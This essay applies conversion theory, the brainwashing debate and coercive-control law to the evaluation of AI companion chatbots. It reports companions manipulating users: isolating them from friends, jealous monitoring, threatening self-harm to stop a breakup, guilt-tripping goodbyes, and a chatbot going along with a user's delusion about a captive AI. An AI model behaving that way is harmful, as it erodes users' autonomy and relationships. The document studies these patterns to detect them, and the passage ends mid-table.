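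Chat logs are a good way to detect that sign. Sociologists usually meet converts after the conversion and must rely on memories it has altered. With Ben's permission, an evaluator could read what he wrote about his friends in the first month. If he described a happy evening with them at the time and now insists that he never enjoyed their company, the evaluator can see that he has revised his account. Evaluators would need the original messages, because a companion that keeps a summary of its user's life may store the revised account and repeat it to the user.

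A revised view of the past can be accurate. A woman who leaves an abusive husband may conclude that she misunderstood ten years of marriage, and she may be right. The four signs can also be absent when a change is less dramatic. Dev has adopted a complete moral outlook, but he has no mission and sees no need to disown his past, so his messages might contain none of them.

### What an AI can supply, and what it can't

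Some of Lofland and Stark's conditions have to come from the user. A chatbot can't cause a bad winter or a failed exam, though a company could aim its advertising at people who have just moved house or separated. Seeking also begins with the user, but a chatbot makes it easy because someone can ask about a dozen philosophies in an evening at home.

An AI can most easily supply the two conditions that held up best in Snow and Phillips's test, attachment and intensive interaction. A user can become attached to a companion without a mutual friend to introduce them. Miss Lee had won several verbal converts, but they became total converts only after she moved into the home of two of them, close to the others. A companion on a phone is available for that kind of intensive interaction from the first day.

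The AI can also affect a person's outside ties. Rambo uses the term encapsulation for the ways groups limit contact with outsiders and other ideas, and distinguishes three kinds. Physical encapsulation takes people somewhere remote, which a chatbot can't do. Social encapsulation fills their free time with group activities, and long evenings of conversation with an AI can have the same effect. Ideological encapsulation prepares them to dismiss what outsiders think. Ben's companion does this when it tells him that nobody else understands him, which gives him a reason to discount a worried friend. Rambo adds that every group uses some encapsulation, so the evaluator has to judge how much there is and what kind.

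An AI relationship usually lacks a group. Converts in these studies joined people who already shared a belief and who supported them when they wavered. A user alone with a chatbot has no congregation to impress or communal house to leave, so the change may be less stable and leaving may be easier. In Greil and Rudy's comparison, the UFO cult came closest to conversion without a group. The researchers who studied it doubted that its members had converted at all, since most were already familiar with such ideas. Solitary users may therefore be more likely to go further in a direction they were already inclined to take than to adopt a wholly new outlook.

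Without a group, a person also loses some protections. Members of a congregation share a doctrine, so they notice when someone starts to believe something much stranger. A doubter there can compare notes with other newcomers. Families tend to notice when a relative moves into a commune, but may think nothing of one who is often on the phone. The group may be missing only at first, since users can find one another online.

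### Depth and legitimacy

These models help show how deep a change goes, but not whether it was legitimate. For example, a man who drinks heavily loses his job and goes to a meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous. He becomes close to his sponsor, stops seeing the friends he drank with and attends a meeting every day. Within a year he calls his old life a lie, attributes most of his past to his addiction and introduces himself as an alcoholic. He meets nearly all of Lofland and Stark's conditions and shows at least three of Snow and Machalek's signs. He may also be sober, grateful and right about himself. Greil and Rudy have used conversion theory to study Alcoholics Anonymous.

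The models can also overlook deception that matters a great deal to whether a conversion was legitimate. Members of Miss Lee's group found most of their recruits by going to religious gatherings and pretending to be seekers themselves, so a recruit might have mistaken a missionary for a fellow searcher. The seven conditions don't account for this deception, because a bond satisfies the fifth condition whether or not the friend was honest.

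Measuring how converts fare afterwards wouldn't settle the matter either. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) say that earlier findings on how conversion affects psychological and social functioning were mixed. Even if most converts were happier, their happiness would have the same limits as other evidence from later approval. Rambo thinks scholars should describe conversion rather than prescribe what counts as genuine, and should state their own values openly when they assess its results. That is sensible advice for a sociologist, but an evaluator has to decide whether a conversion was genuine.

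The sixth condition comes closest to providing one, because people with no outside ties have fewer alternatives and would lose more by leaving. But the evaluator still needs to know why the person has so few ties. Some of Lofland and Stark's converts had few close friends to begin with. The man in Alcoholics Anonymous gave up his drinking friends for a reason he could explain and they could dispute. It is more worrying if the group or the AI itself weakened the ties, by means that had nothing to do with whether the friends were good for the person.

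A deep change still deserves attention, since more is at stake if it was engineered. The conditions could help a company decide which long relationships to review first. They shouldn't count as evidence of wrongdoing, because the company would then be treating grief, loneliness and enthusiasm as signs of abuse.

### Ben and Chloe as converts

Ben meets most of the conditions. He came to the app after a bad winter, became attached to his companion, talked to it constantly and lost touch with his friends. He wasn't looking for a new philosophy, but neither were most members of Nichiren Shoshu. His conversion is affectional, one of Lofland and Skonovd's six types. The companion didn't coerce him in their sense, but it could still have influenced him improperly, because affection can also be used to bypass someone's judgment.

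Suppose Ben had joined a choir instead, spent every evening with the singers, drifted away from his old friends and decided those friendships were shallow. Under the model, the two cases would look almost the same. But the singers wouldn't sulk when he saw other people, and he could keep in touch with some of them if he left the choir. An evaluator who only counted the model's conditions would miss this difference, which is easy to see in the replies to his weekend plans.

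Chloe has gone further than Ben. She has left her job for the cause, so by Lofland and Stark's standard she is a total convert. Their model, though, assumes that the belief exists before the convert adopts it. Miss Lee had a doctrine and used it to answer a convert's doubts, but Chloe's chatbot had no settled view to win her over to. Rambo points out that missionaries are influenced by the people they hope to convert. In Chloe's case this influence was so strong that the roles of missionary and convert hardly apply, because many of the opinions she accepted from the chatbot had come from her.

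Stage models can therefore show how committed Chloe is, but they do little to explain why she believes this particular story. To find out, an evaluator would have to read the conversations and note who introduced each new element, and whether the chatbot ever gave her a reason to doubt it. Researchers who examine reported spirals between users and chatbots face the same task. If Chloe supplied most of the story, the chatbot may have only kept agreeing with her rather than recruiting her.

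## The dispute over brainwashing

Many people who heard Chloe's story would say that the chatbot had brainwashed her. Brainwashing, or thought reform, is the supposed use of a set of techniques to replace a person's convictions against their will. If such techniques existed, an evaluator could simply look for them in the transcripts. Since the 1950s, researchers have argued about whether such techniques exist, first in the case of prisoners of war and then in the case of new religions. Meanwhile, families and courts acted on the idea, sometimes with bad results.

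### From prison camps to new religions

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in 1950 as a translation of the Chinese *hsi nao*, "wash brain". During the Korean War some American prisoners cooperated with their Chinese captors, and a few changed sides. Americans could explain this as brainwashing without calling anyone a coward or a traitor, and officials also used the idea to discredit prisoners' confessions of germ warfare. But in 1956 the US Army reported that government agencies had failed to find one conclusively documented case among American prisoners in Korea. The CIA spent years looking for a practical method of brainwashing, testing LSD and electric shocks among other things, but never found a reliable one.

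The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton helped examine the returning prisoners in 1953 and sailed home with a group of them. He found that their thinking soon went back to normal. The next year he stopped in Hong Kong, where he met people who had been through a much more intensive programme inside China, and stayed 17 months to study them. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes 40 people, none of them prisoners of war from Korea. Twenty-five were Western civilians, about half of them missionaries, whom the Chinese authorities had imprisoned as spies. The other 15 were Chinese intellectuals who had gone through the programme at universities or special "revolutionary colleges".

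The programme combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past, with re-education in Communist beliefs. In prison, much of the pressure came from cellmates. Edgar Schein's *Coercive Persuasion*, also from 1961, reports that Soviet interrogators tended to isolate a prisoner, whereas the Chinese put him in a small group of people further along in their own reform. Schein found no sign that either country had used Pavlov's work on conditioning, although popular accounts supposed they had.

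The immediate effects could be severe. Lifton met a French doctor five days after the doctor's release from three and a half years in prison. Before he would talk, the doctor wanted to know whether Lifton was on the people's side or the imperialists'. Lasting belief was much rarer. The forensic psychologist Dick Anthony, quoted by his opponent Zablocki (2005), counts only two of Lifton's 40 subjects and one or two of Schein's 15 who came out expressing sympathy for Communism. None of them became Communists. But some of Lifton's Chinese subjects still felt like traitors and feared the Party long after they had escaped.

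These methods were therefore much better at producing confessions, obedience and fear than at producing conviction, even when captors controlled everything in a prisoner's life for years. A chatbot has nothing like that control. However, most of the Chinese subjects had left the mainland, often because they reacted badly to the programme. People it had won over would have had less reason to leave, so the samples probably include too few of them. Lifton thought some people, especially the young, had experienced thought reform as a way of realising their potential.

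### Three checklists

Lifton drew eight criteria from his interviews to help people judge whether another environment was "just like brainwashing". He called the overall pattern ideological totalism, meaning the combination of an extreme, all-or-nothing ideology with a similar tendency in the people who adopt it.

| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what people see, hear, read and say, and tries to control what they tell themselves |
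| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events and feelings that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | Everything is either pure or impure, and members must keep striving for a perfection nobody can reach |
| Cult of confession | Members must reveal everything about themselves, and even confess to things they haven't done |
| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine, which also claims to be scientific |
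| Loading the language | Stock phrases put an end to difficult questions |
| Doctrine over person | When experience contradicts the doctrine, people must reinterpret the experience |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist and who doesn't |

Lifton wrote that no environment is completely totalist and that many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs of totalism. He also thought a person could gain something even from an extreme environment if they were able to leave and make sense of the experience.

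In the 1970s and 1980s, as parents worried about children who had joined new religions, Lifton's chapter on the eight criteria became a handbook. He heard that people who tried to talk members out of these groups were using it, and that the groups' leaders were studying it too, ostensibly to avoid what it described. AI companies could use any published checklist to remove the telltale phrases from a chatbot's replies without changing how it treats its users.

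Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had also studied prisoners from the Korean War, applied the idea to new religions. In *Cults in Our Midst* she lists six conditions that make thought reform possible:

1. The group keeps people unaware of how it is changing them, one step at a time.
2. It controls their surroundings, and especially their time.
3. It makes them feel powerless.
4. It uses rewards and punishments to suppress behaviour that reflects who they used to be.
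5. It uses them again to teach its beliefs and the behaviour it approves of.
6. Its system of ideas is closed, and only the leaders can change it.

Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church who became a counsellor, sorts the methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion, which gives his checklist the name BITE. He lists many examples under each heading, from regulating how much people sleep to making them afraid of leaving.

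Neither list has been validated as a diagnostic test would need to be. Singer's conditions rest largely on her clinical judgment. Hassan tested his model in a survey for his doctorate and found that answers to the items tended to correlate, which suggests that they measure something in common. To show that the checklist identifies wrongful influence, researchers would have to apply it to groups and relationships already classified by another method, then count the mistakes. Neither list has such error rates, or a threshold for how many items indicate wrongful influence.

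Without such a rule, a long checklist will find something wrong almost everywhere. Suppose it has 40 items, and each has a 5% chance of turning up in a perfectly good close relationship, independently of the others. The chance that a good relationship shows at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

An evaluator who treated any single item as a warning would flag 87% of good relationships.

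### The sceptics' case

Most sociologists who studied new religions rejected the theory. One of their objections, which Robbins makes in *Constructing cultist mind control*, is that the word "brainwashing" is inherently a value judgment. He quotes the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's remark that people reserve the term for influence they disapprove of. On this view, the word stigmatises a group mostly through its connotations, whatever researchers have found about what the group does. If Ana's parents were cattle farmers, they might well say that the assistant had brainwashed her, and they would be describing their own feelings about vegetarians.

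The best-known evidence comes from *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) by the British sociologist Eileen Barker. She spent nearly seven years studying the Unification Church, which grew out of the movement Lofland and Stark observed. She attended its workshops and gathered information from members, former members, their families, people who had considered joining but didn't, and outsiders from similar backgrounds. This let her compare joiners with non-joiners, which Snow and Phillips couldn't do with their testimonies from committed Buddhists.

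Barker found no evidence that the church kidnapped or confined recruits. It didn't deprive them of sleep at the workshops, and the lectures didn't put anyone in a trance. Of those who attended a two-day workshop, fewer than 25% joined for more than a week, and 5% were full-time members a year later. Of everyone who visited a church centre at least once, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement two years later. Barker concluded that brainwashing couldn't explain why so many people declined to join, or why so many members later left voluntarily.

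James T. Richardson made a similar argument about whole movements. If new religions had powerful techniques for changing minds, they should have grown quickly, but most have had little success recruiting or keeping members. This fits the research on active converts, who often try out a group and then move on.

Anthony charges that brainwashing theorists claim the authority of Lifton and Schein's prison studies while describing a quite different model, one the CIA had tried and failed to make work. The controller puts a person in a confused, suggestible state to wipe out their old loyalties, then implants new ones. On Anthony's reading, the prison studies refuted this model. Physical force made prisoners take part but didn't make them believe, the few who were influenced already leaned that way, and their capacity to think remained intact. New religions use no comparable force, so it would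 be surprising if they could change people's beliefs more than a prison could.

Together these arguments make a strong case that no technique works on everyone, but they show less about the 5% who stayed. Barker's figures can't rule out that the church treated some of them unfairly, because a method that fails with most people may still work, by improper means, on a few.

### Zablocki's reply and the cost of leaving

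The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki accepted that brainwashing doesn't explain why people join groups with charismatic leaders. In his theory, these groups can attract recruits in ordinary ways, and some of them then put some members through a process that makes it very hard to leave.

According to Zablocki, the group first strips away the member's old convictions and ties through repeated confession and unpredictable shifts between approval and rejection. The member then learns to depend on the group for both beliefs and comfort. Finally, often with a sense of rebirth, they come to feel that the new convictions are their own. He calls the result a deployable agent, someone who keeps obeying uncritically when nobody is watching.

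His measure of the process is exit cost, meaning what a person feels they would lose by leaving. He suggests thinking of it as the bribe it would take to make them go. If a member would leave for $10,000 one year and would want $100,000 the next, their exit cost has risen by $90,000. Where the losses are emotional and no sum makes sense, he would use a questionnaire, as psychologists do for self-esteem. The theory predicts that exit cost, $E$, is higher after the process than before it:

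$$E_{\text{after}} > E_{\text{before}}$$

He denies that this has anything to do with destroying free will. In his view, a brainwashed member can leave, though with great difficulty, just as some people overcome addictions and some battered wives leave their husbands.

Anthony, one of the sceptics, replied that Zablocki had only renamed involuntary commitment and had no test to distinguish it from ordinary religious devotion. He argued that if totalist groups trapped people, members should leave them less often than people leave other groups, and Zablocki had admitted that there was no evidence of this. Zablocki answered that turnover is the wrong measure, because a group can lose most of its newcomers and still have a core of members who rarely leave. He is right, but his claim then depends on measuring individual members before and after the process, which is much harder than getting membership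 figures.

Zablocki then divided Anthony's chapter into 98 claims and concluded that none was a relevant and correct criticism. He was judging criticism of his own theory, so he wasn't impartial. For example, he dismissed the prison results as irrelevant because his theory doesn't rest on them. Yet one of his hypotheses is that the process in new religions generally resembles the one Lifton and Schein observed. If similar steps produced so few believers in China, he needs to explain why they would work better in a commune. One possible explanation is that commune members joined willingly and already believe much of what they hear, while the missionaries in Lifton's study had strong reasons to resist.

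Even if Zablocki is right, his theory can't show that a change of values was illegitimate. He describes brainwashing as an ethically neutral process and doesn't claim that the resulting self is false. Exit cost can't show illegitimacy either, since it rises in any happy marriage, and a husband who would refuse a million dollars to leave his wife isn't her captive. The bribe someone would accept also depends on how badly they need money, so Ben might give up his companion for less than a richer man would want for one he cared about far less.

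An evaluator learns more from exit cost by also asking what the person expects to lose and how that came about. The husband would lose someone he loves, while Ben would lose his companion, the only one he talks to, partly because it put him off everybody else. Some feared losses may also be imaginary. If Ben believes his friends no longer want to hear from him, an evaluator can check whether the companion told him so, and Ben can ring one of them to find out whether it's true.

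### What psychologists and courts decided

In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect techniques of persuasion and control. The task force concluded that these techniques had seriously harmed thousands of people. In February 1987, before the task force had submitted its final report, the APA signed a brief in a court case arguing that theories like Singer's had no empirical proof. The APA later moved to withdraw its signature because the report was still unfinished. That May its board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the report for lacking "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that it required.

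Each side has cited this episode selectively. The board rejected the report, but it also said that it didn't have enough information to take a position on the issue. Critics of the brainwashing theory can fairly say that Singer's task force failed to establish it, but not that the APA formally found it false.

The decisive court ruling came in *US v. Fishman* (1990). Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman, a member of the Church of Scientology, with mail fraud, and he pleaded insanity, claiming that the church had brainwashed him. His lawyers wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify. Under the rule that applied, experts could rely only on theories generally accepted in the field. The court found that Singer and Ofshe's theory of thought reform was not generally accepted, and excluded their testimony. Anthony had advised the government. American courts have generally rejected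 such evidence since, which has also affected civil suits by former members.

The ruling concerned what experts could tell a jury. It didn't establish that religious groups always treat their members fairly. Anthony himself said that no reasonable person doubts that people can be influenced against their interests, and that courts should judge such claims on the facts. An evaluator can use Ben's transcripts to judge whether he was influenced against his interests, without any theory of brainwashing.

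Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, consider why scholars never settled the dispute over brainwashing. They point out that the field had no agreed standards for resolving disagreements. Experts on both sides testified in court, some could make a good living from it, and some of the religious groups sponsored academic work. The scholars were also unclear about whether brainwashing meant an organisation's programme or the psychological condition it produces. Researchers who study AI companions could easily repeat this confusion. A company's logs can show that a companion discouraged its users from seeing friends, but not how this affected each user. Nor does Ben's loneliness prove that the companion caused it.

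### Deprogramming

A false finding of brainwashing could do serious harm. From the 1970s, some families hired deprogrammers, who seized adult members of new religions, held them somewhere private and argued with them for days until they renounced their beliefs. The theory of brainwashing seemed to justify this. If a daughter's convictions weren't really hers, her parents could see locking her in a room as restoring her own wishes, and could take her insistence that she was happy and had chosen freely as another symptom.

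In 1991 a mother hired deprogrammers for her 18-year-old son, Jason Scott, who belonged to a Pentecostal church. They held him for five days. He kept his faith, and in 1995 a jury awarded him several million dollars in damages. The deprogrammers met Singer's conditions more fully than the workshops Barker attended did, since they controlled his surroundings completely, left him powerless and rewarded him only for agreeing.

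Deprogramming also distorted the evidence. Zablocki relied partly on interviews in which many former members, and even former leaders, described brainwashing. Anthony's side replied that these people had often learned the idea from campaigners against cults, and that it let them return to ordinary life without being blamed for having joined. Zablocki called this mere opinion. Each side could be right about different people. Interviewers could at least record how each person left and whom they had talked to since, then compare people who left on their own with people whom deprogrammers had persuaded.

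Interventions milder than kidnapping can go wrong in the same way. A company that decided Chloe was brainwashed might close her account overnight. If it did the same to a user like Ana by mistake, it would be punishing her for being persuaded by fair argument. Even if the company was right about Chloe, closing her account might reinforce her belief that someone was holding the AI captive. The company's response should therefore leave the user free to reject it. The chatbot could stop playing along with Chloe's story, explain why, and suggest that she discuss it with someone she trusts, which would do little harm if the company had misjudged her.

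### What low conversion rates mean for AI

Companies could easily use the sceptics' argument to defend companion apps. Most people who try one presumably keep their values and their friends, and many soon delete it. That would be good evidence that the app doesn't use a technique that works on everyone, but it wouldn't show that the company treats its users fairly, since an email scam is still fraud even if it fools only one recipient in 10,000.

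The low rates that reassured people about a small religion would also amount to many people at the scale of AI. Barker found that at most one in 200 people were still in the Unification Church after two years. In a service with a billion users, that rate would be five million people. There is no reason to expect a chatbot to match it, but even one in 100,000 would be 10,000 people, while the church never had more than a few thousand full-time members in the United States.

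Zablocki predicts that a group will brainwash members only if doing so saves more resources than it uses, since the process takes up a lot of other members' time and the benefit is that the group no longer has to watch people. An AI companion can spend every evening with each of its users for very little money. But most companies want subscribers and have no use for deployable agents, and to keep subscribers it is enough if leaving feels bad. The full process would be unnecessary, so an evaluator who looked only for confession, humiliation and rebirth could miss a simpler process that also raises exit cost.

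Another of Zablocki's ideas suits AI better than it suited religion. He would distinguish uncritical obedience from real agreement by the order in which people change their minds. If a leader and a follower agree because each has thought about the question, either may change their mind first, but a follower who is merely obeying always does so soon after the leader. Providers change their models on known dates, so an evaluator could check whether Dev's opinions shift soon after an update changes his adviser's. The evaluator would have to interpret the result carefully, because a sensible patient also changes her mind after her doctor does. It would be more worrying if Dev took up the new view as readily as the old one and couldn't say what had changed.

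### Lifton's criteria in a chat log

Lifton's criteria are still a useful checklist if an evaluator knows which of them a transcript can show and how often they occur in institutions that most people accept. The table checks them against a monastery and a political party.

| Criterion | Counterpart in a monastery or party | What a chat log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | An enclosed order limits visits and reading | Attempts to discourage other sources, but not what the user reads or whom they see |
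| Mystical manipulation | A party stages a "spontaneous" show of support | Little without the provider's instructions to the model |
| Demand for purity | Monks examine their consciences; parties expect loyalty | Replies that treat ordinary doubts or friendships as betrayals |
| Cult of confession | Monks confess regularly | Whether the AI presses for secrets and uses them later |
| Sacred science | Both have a creed or a programme | How the AI responds when the user questions its view |
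| Loading the language | Both have their own vocabulary | Pet phrases that end a discussion |
| Doctrine over person | A monk may learn to see doubt as temptation | Replies that explain away what the user has experienced |
| Dispensing of existence | Both can expel people | Replies that treat outsiders as worthless or not fully real |

A strict monastery has a counterpart for nearly everything in the table, yet few people think monks are victims. Zablocki himself faced this problem in 1971, when he compared thought reform with the training of new members at the Bruderhof, a Christian commune. He found the two processes similar in structure but described them as very different, because thought reform was coercive and exploitative while the Bruderhof's training was voluntary and loving. The checklist doesn't capture that difference. Unlike Ben, who had no warning, a novice usually knows the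 rules before entering and has a long trial period in which to leave.

Some of the criteria are also poor signs in a chat because close relationships share them. Couples have pet phrases, and people use AI companions to talk about things they wouldn't tell anyone else. The most useful criteria concern a person's judgment or alternatives: milieu control, sacred science, doctrine over person and the dispensing of existence. Suppose Ben writes that he had a lovely evening with an old friend, and the companion replies that he was only pretending to enjoy it. That reply is an example of doctrine over person, and if the companion responds this way every time, it helps explain how Ben came to think that human friendship is shallow.

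Chloe's chats would also meet several of Lifton's criteria. She and the chatbot have a private vocabulary, and they may divide people into those who understand the AI's captivity and those who don't. But Lifton's criteria and Lofland and Stark's model assume a group with a doctrine to teach, and Zablocki's definition requires a group that aims to produce deployable agents, and Chloe dealt with neither kind of group.

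Dev's adviser might show none of the eight. Lifton's discussion of education is more helpful. He describes a seminar at an American women's college where one teacher said that the staff were brainwashing their students, since they too had definite ideas about what the students should think. Another denied any resemblance. A third suggested that teachers should hold their beliefs with a certain tension, keeping in mind the limits of those beliefs and the alternatives to them. Lifton preferred this answer, and he contrasted it with a university department whose head assigns rival theories only so that students can ridicule them. An evaluator could ask Dev's adviser for the best objections to its own moral views, then ask a philosopher who holds the opposite views whether those are the objections they would make. If the adviser can state the objections well but never mentioned them to Dev, it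 gave him a one-sided moral education.

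## Coercive control as a standard for companion AI

Theories of brainwashing depend on showing that someone's convictions aren't really theirs, and nobody has found a reliable way to do this. Research on domestic abuse offers a standard that avoids this difficulty. In his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, the American sociologist Evan Stark argued that police and courts misunderstood abusive relationships because they looked for separate assaults. Many abused women had few serious injuries, but their partners decided whom they could see, checked where they had been, made rules about how they dressed and cleaned, and frightened them into keeping those rules. Each of these acts might look trivial alone, but together they stopped a woman from running her own life, and Stark regarded this loss of liberty as the central harm.

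Coercive control is a pattern of behavior that takes away a partner's freedom over time by isolating, monitoring, regulating and frightening them. Establishing it doesn't require proof that the victim's mind was changed. A woman can see exactly what her husband is doing, despise him for it and still be under his control. Another woman may have come to agree that her husband should choose her clothes. An investigator doesn't need to settle whether that belief is truly hers, and can instead find out what happens when she chooses her clothes herself.

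To think well about how to live, people usually need others to argue with, some time to themselves and the freedom to act on a different conclusion. If a companion app has taken these away, an evaluator can observe the loss and has reason to suspect the user's new values. This is only indirect evidence about whether the change was reasoned, since a controlled wife might reason her way to vegetarianism like anyone else.

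### The offence in England and Wales

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove four things about the accused, A, and the victim, B:

1. A repeatedly or continuously behaved towards B in a controlling or coercive way.
2. A and B were "personally connected" at the time. They might be relatives, parents of the same child, or present or former spouses or intimate partners.
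3. The behaviour had a serious effect on B. Either B feared on at least two occasions that A would use violence against them, or B suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected their day-to-day life.
4. A knew or ought to have known that it would have this effect. A "ought to know" whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know.

A has a defence if the behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances and A believed it was in B's best interests, unless it made B fear violence. This might protect a wife who keeps the car keys from a husband with dementia.

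Police officers are used to dealing with incidents, so the government's guidance on the offence, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), tells them to look beyond the event that led to the call. Much of an abuser's conduct may seem harmless in isolation, and victims may not realise that it forms a pattern. The examples range from blocking doors to criticising someone's choice of friends. Police recorded 4,246 of these offences in the year to March 2017 and 41,626 in the year to March 2022. The rise is probably due more to better recognition than to an increase in abuse.

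The guidance describes the pattern as intentional, but the Act also covers people who ought to know how their behaviour affects someone. That wider test suits companion AI because a company might have plenty of evidence of harm without wanting to control anyone.

Lawmakers have also considered control by groups. In May 2024 France made it an offence to put or keep someone in a state of psychological or physical subjection. The offence covers serious or repeated pressure, and techniques likely to alter a person's judgment, if they seriously damage the person's health or lead to an act that seriously harms them. It doesn't require a family or romantic tie, which makes it closer to a chatbot user's situation, but its reference to techniques that alter judgment revives the argument over whether such techniques exist. In 2025 the parliament of the Australian state of Victoria opened an inquiry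 into how cults and organised fringe groups recruit people and how this affects them.

Section 76 doesn't cover companion apps, because a chatbot isn't a person and its maker isn't the user's partner or relative. Evaluators can still borrow its other criteria, which are repeated conduct, a serious effect and someone who should have known about that effect.

### What a chatbot can do with words

Some forms of control require physical power or a hold over someone's money. In one of the guidance's case studies, Piotr punishes his disabled partner, Ewa, by hiding her medication and taking her wheelchair to work with him so that she can't leave the house. A chatbot can't do that, but it can still exert a good deal of control through conversation.

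| Element | Possible through conversation | Needs other powers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Criticising friends; claiming that nobody else understands the user | Intercepting calls; hiding a passport |
| Monitoring | Asking where the user is and whom they are with | Tracking their phone; reading their messages |
| Regulation of daily life | Objecting to clothes or plans; demanding regular contact | Withholding money, medicine or transport |
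| Threats | Threatening to leave or to harm itself | Violence; taking the children |
| Dependency | Offering constant comfort; asking for care in return | Controlling income or housing |
| Obstruction of leaving | Pleading, guilt, ignoring a goodbye | Locking a door; following someone who has left |

A companion would gain some of the powers in the last column if it also managed its user's messages, calendar and payments.

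There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage isolation. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues drew on interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on the companion service Character.AI. One chatbot recommended cutting off contact with someone and then suggested wording for the message. Another complained that parents ruin the fun and proposed running away. These examples establish that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

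A companion can advise a user to end a friendship without being controlling, since some friends are bad for people. An evaluator should check whether the companion gave a reason that applied to that friend, and whether it responds the same way whoever the user mentions. Contact with friends can also shrink without any discouragement, because someone who felt better after talking to a companion may turn to it again instead of ringing a friend. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, cite a randomised trial in which some people's relationships with an AI companion took time and energy away from their relationships with other people. If a user's social life shrinks, an evaluator should therefore read the companion's replies to see whether it encouraged this.

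### Jealousy, rules and threats

Chen and Hiniker's own study contains the closest parallels to the behaviour Stark described. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion became jealous when it learned she had a boyfriend, so she started calling the boyfriend her best friend, and it responded a little more warmly. When she went to see him, it sent her phone notifications asking where she was and why she was with somebody else. When another woman mentioned that she was putting on a dress for a party, her companion told her to change because she would attract attention.

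The guidance tells police to look for changes in a victim's behavior, and the first woman's choice of words is a small example. But a human partner's rules work because breaking them has consequences, whereas her companion had no way to check where she was, and the other companion couldn't stop anyone from wearing a dress.

A chatbot can create one consequence by threatening to hurt itself. When the woman with the dress wanted to break up, her companion said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship. Human abusers make this threat too, and it requires only that the victim cares about them. Her fear wouldn't count as fear of violence under section 76, which requires victims to fear violence against themselves, but such a threat could cause serious distress.

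Some jealous companions are doing what their users want, since people choose to role-play with possessive characters. A companion's reaction to a plain request to stop is therefore a better sign of coercive control than jealousy. Two women in the study told their companions to stop turning every conversation towards sex. One companion apologised and soon started again, and the other replied that sexuality was part of his nature. Users who can't end an unwanted topic by asking have less control over the relationship than they might expect from the app's settings.

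### Being needed

A companion can also keep someone more gently, by seeming to need them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion every morning that she loved him, but he kept asking whether she meant it. A student complained to his companion that he was tired of studying, hoping for sympathy, but ended up comforting the companion after it said it was afraid he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

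Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest that such behaviour can trap users through their own kindness. They quote a user of the companion app Replika who realised that the companion seemed to exist only through their conversations. The user felt negligent for having created it without understanding this, and wanted to be sure it would be all right if they could no longer talk to it. Knox and colleagues present their account of causes and harms as hypotheses, but it explains how a user might feel unable to leave even if the companion never threatens them. Chloe's captive AI may have a similar hold on her, because she believes its freedom depends on her.

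Money matters too, though much less than in many marriages. One woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. The company profited from these quarrels, which is a good reason to investigate them, but we can't tell from her account whether anyone designed them for that purpose. Paying for a few extra messages is also a much smaller loss than the home or income a financially dependent spouse may lose by leaving.

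### Saying goodbye and leaving for good

The best-documented element of coercive control in companion AI is obstructing users who try to leave. Harvard D3, an institute at Harvard University, describes an audit of five major companion platforms from Julian De Freitas's research. On all five, companions used emotionally manipulative tactics when users signalled they were about to end a conversation. Some replies made users feel guilty for going, and others suggested they weren't free to go.

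Ending a conversation is different from ending a relationship. Someone who stays ten more minutes every night may still be able to delete the app in the morning. The two are connected if a user gradually learns that leaving always leads to a scene, but the audit concerns the nightly goodbye. Chen and Hiniker provide some evidence about permanent endings. One woman decided to delete her companion after an exam, and its farewell made her doubt her decision. When she logged back in years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. Six of the 16 participants had ended their relationships with their companions before taking part.

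The main objection to comparing companion apps with abusive partners is that a user can delete an app in seconds, and it can't come after them. Abuse by a human partner often gets worse after a separation, according to the guidance, and victims may stay because they fear for their safety, depend on the abuser for housing or want to protect their children. People who ask why such a victim doesn't just leave misunderstand the situation, but the question is much fairer when the partner is an app.

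It isn't always fair, though, because a companion can make leaving harder by weakening a user's other relationships. Ben could delete his app tonight, but he would then have nobody to talk to, partly because of the app. The standard applies to companion AI mainly in cases like his, where leaving is hard because of what the user has lost elsewhere.

Evaluators can test for obstruction fairly easily. A simulated user could say goodnight, announce a week's break, or end the relationship, and repeat the message if the companion resists. A companion that says it will miss the user and then accepts the decision behaves much as a friend would. One that still argues after the third goodbye needs a good reason, such as keeping a suicidal user in the conversation until help arrives. Companions could also make endings easier. Knox and colleagues point out that some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the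 1990s, grew up and left home with a partner, so owners could stop looking after them without feeling that they had let a pet die.

### Conversations from 110 users

The interviews offer vivid examples from a few people, and some of the same stories appear in both Chen and Hiniker's study and the paper by Hiniker and colleagues. All participants chose which parts of their chats to share, and some had posted publicly about their AI relationships. A larger study of real conversations gives some idea of how common such examples are.

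In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Annotators checked users' messages for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. They also looked for harms with some visible connection to the AI.

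| What annotators found | Conversations | Share of all 114 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one overreliance behaviour | 72 | 63.2% |
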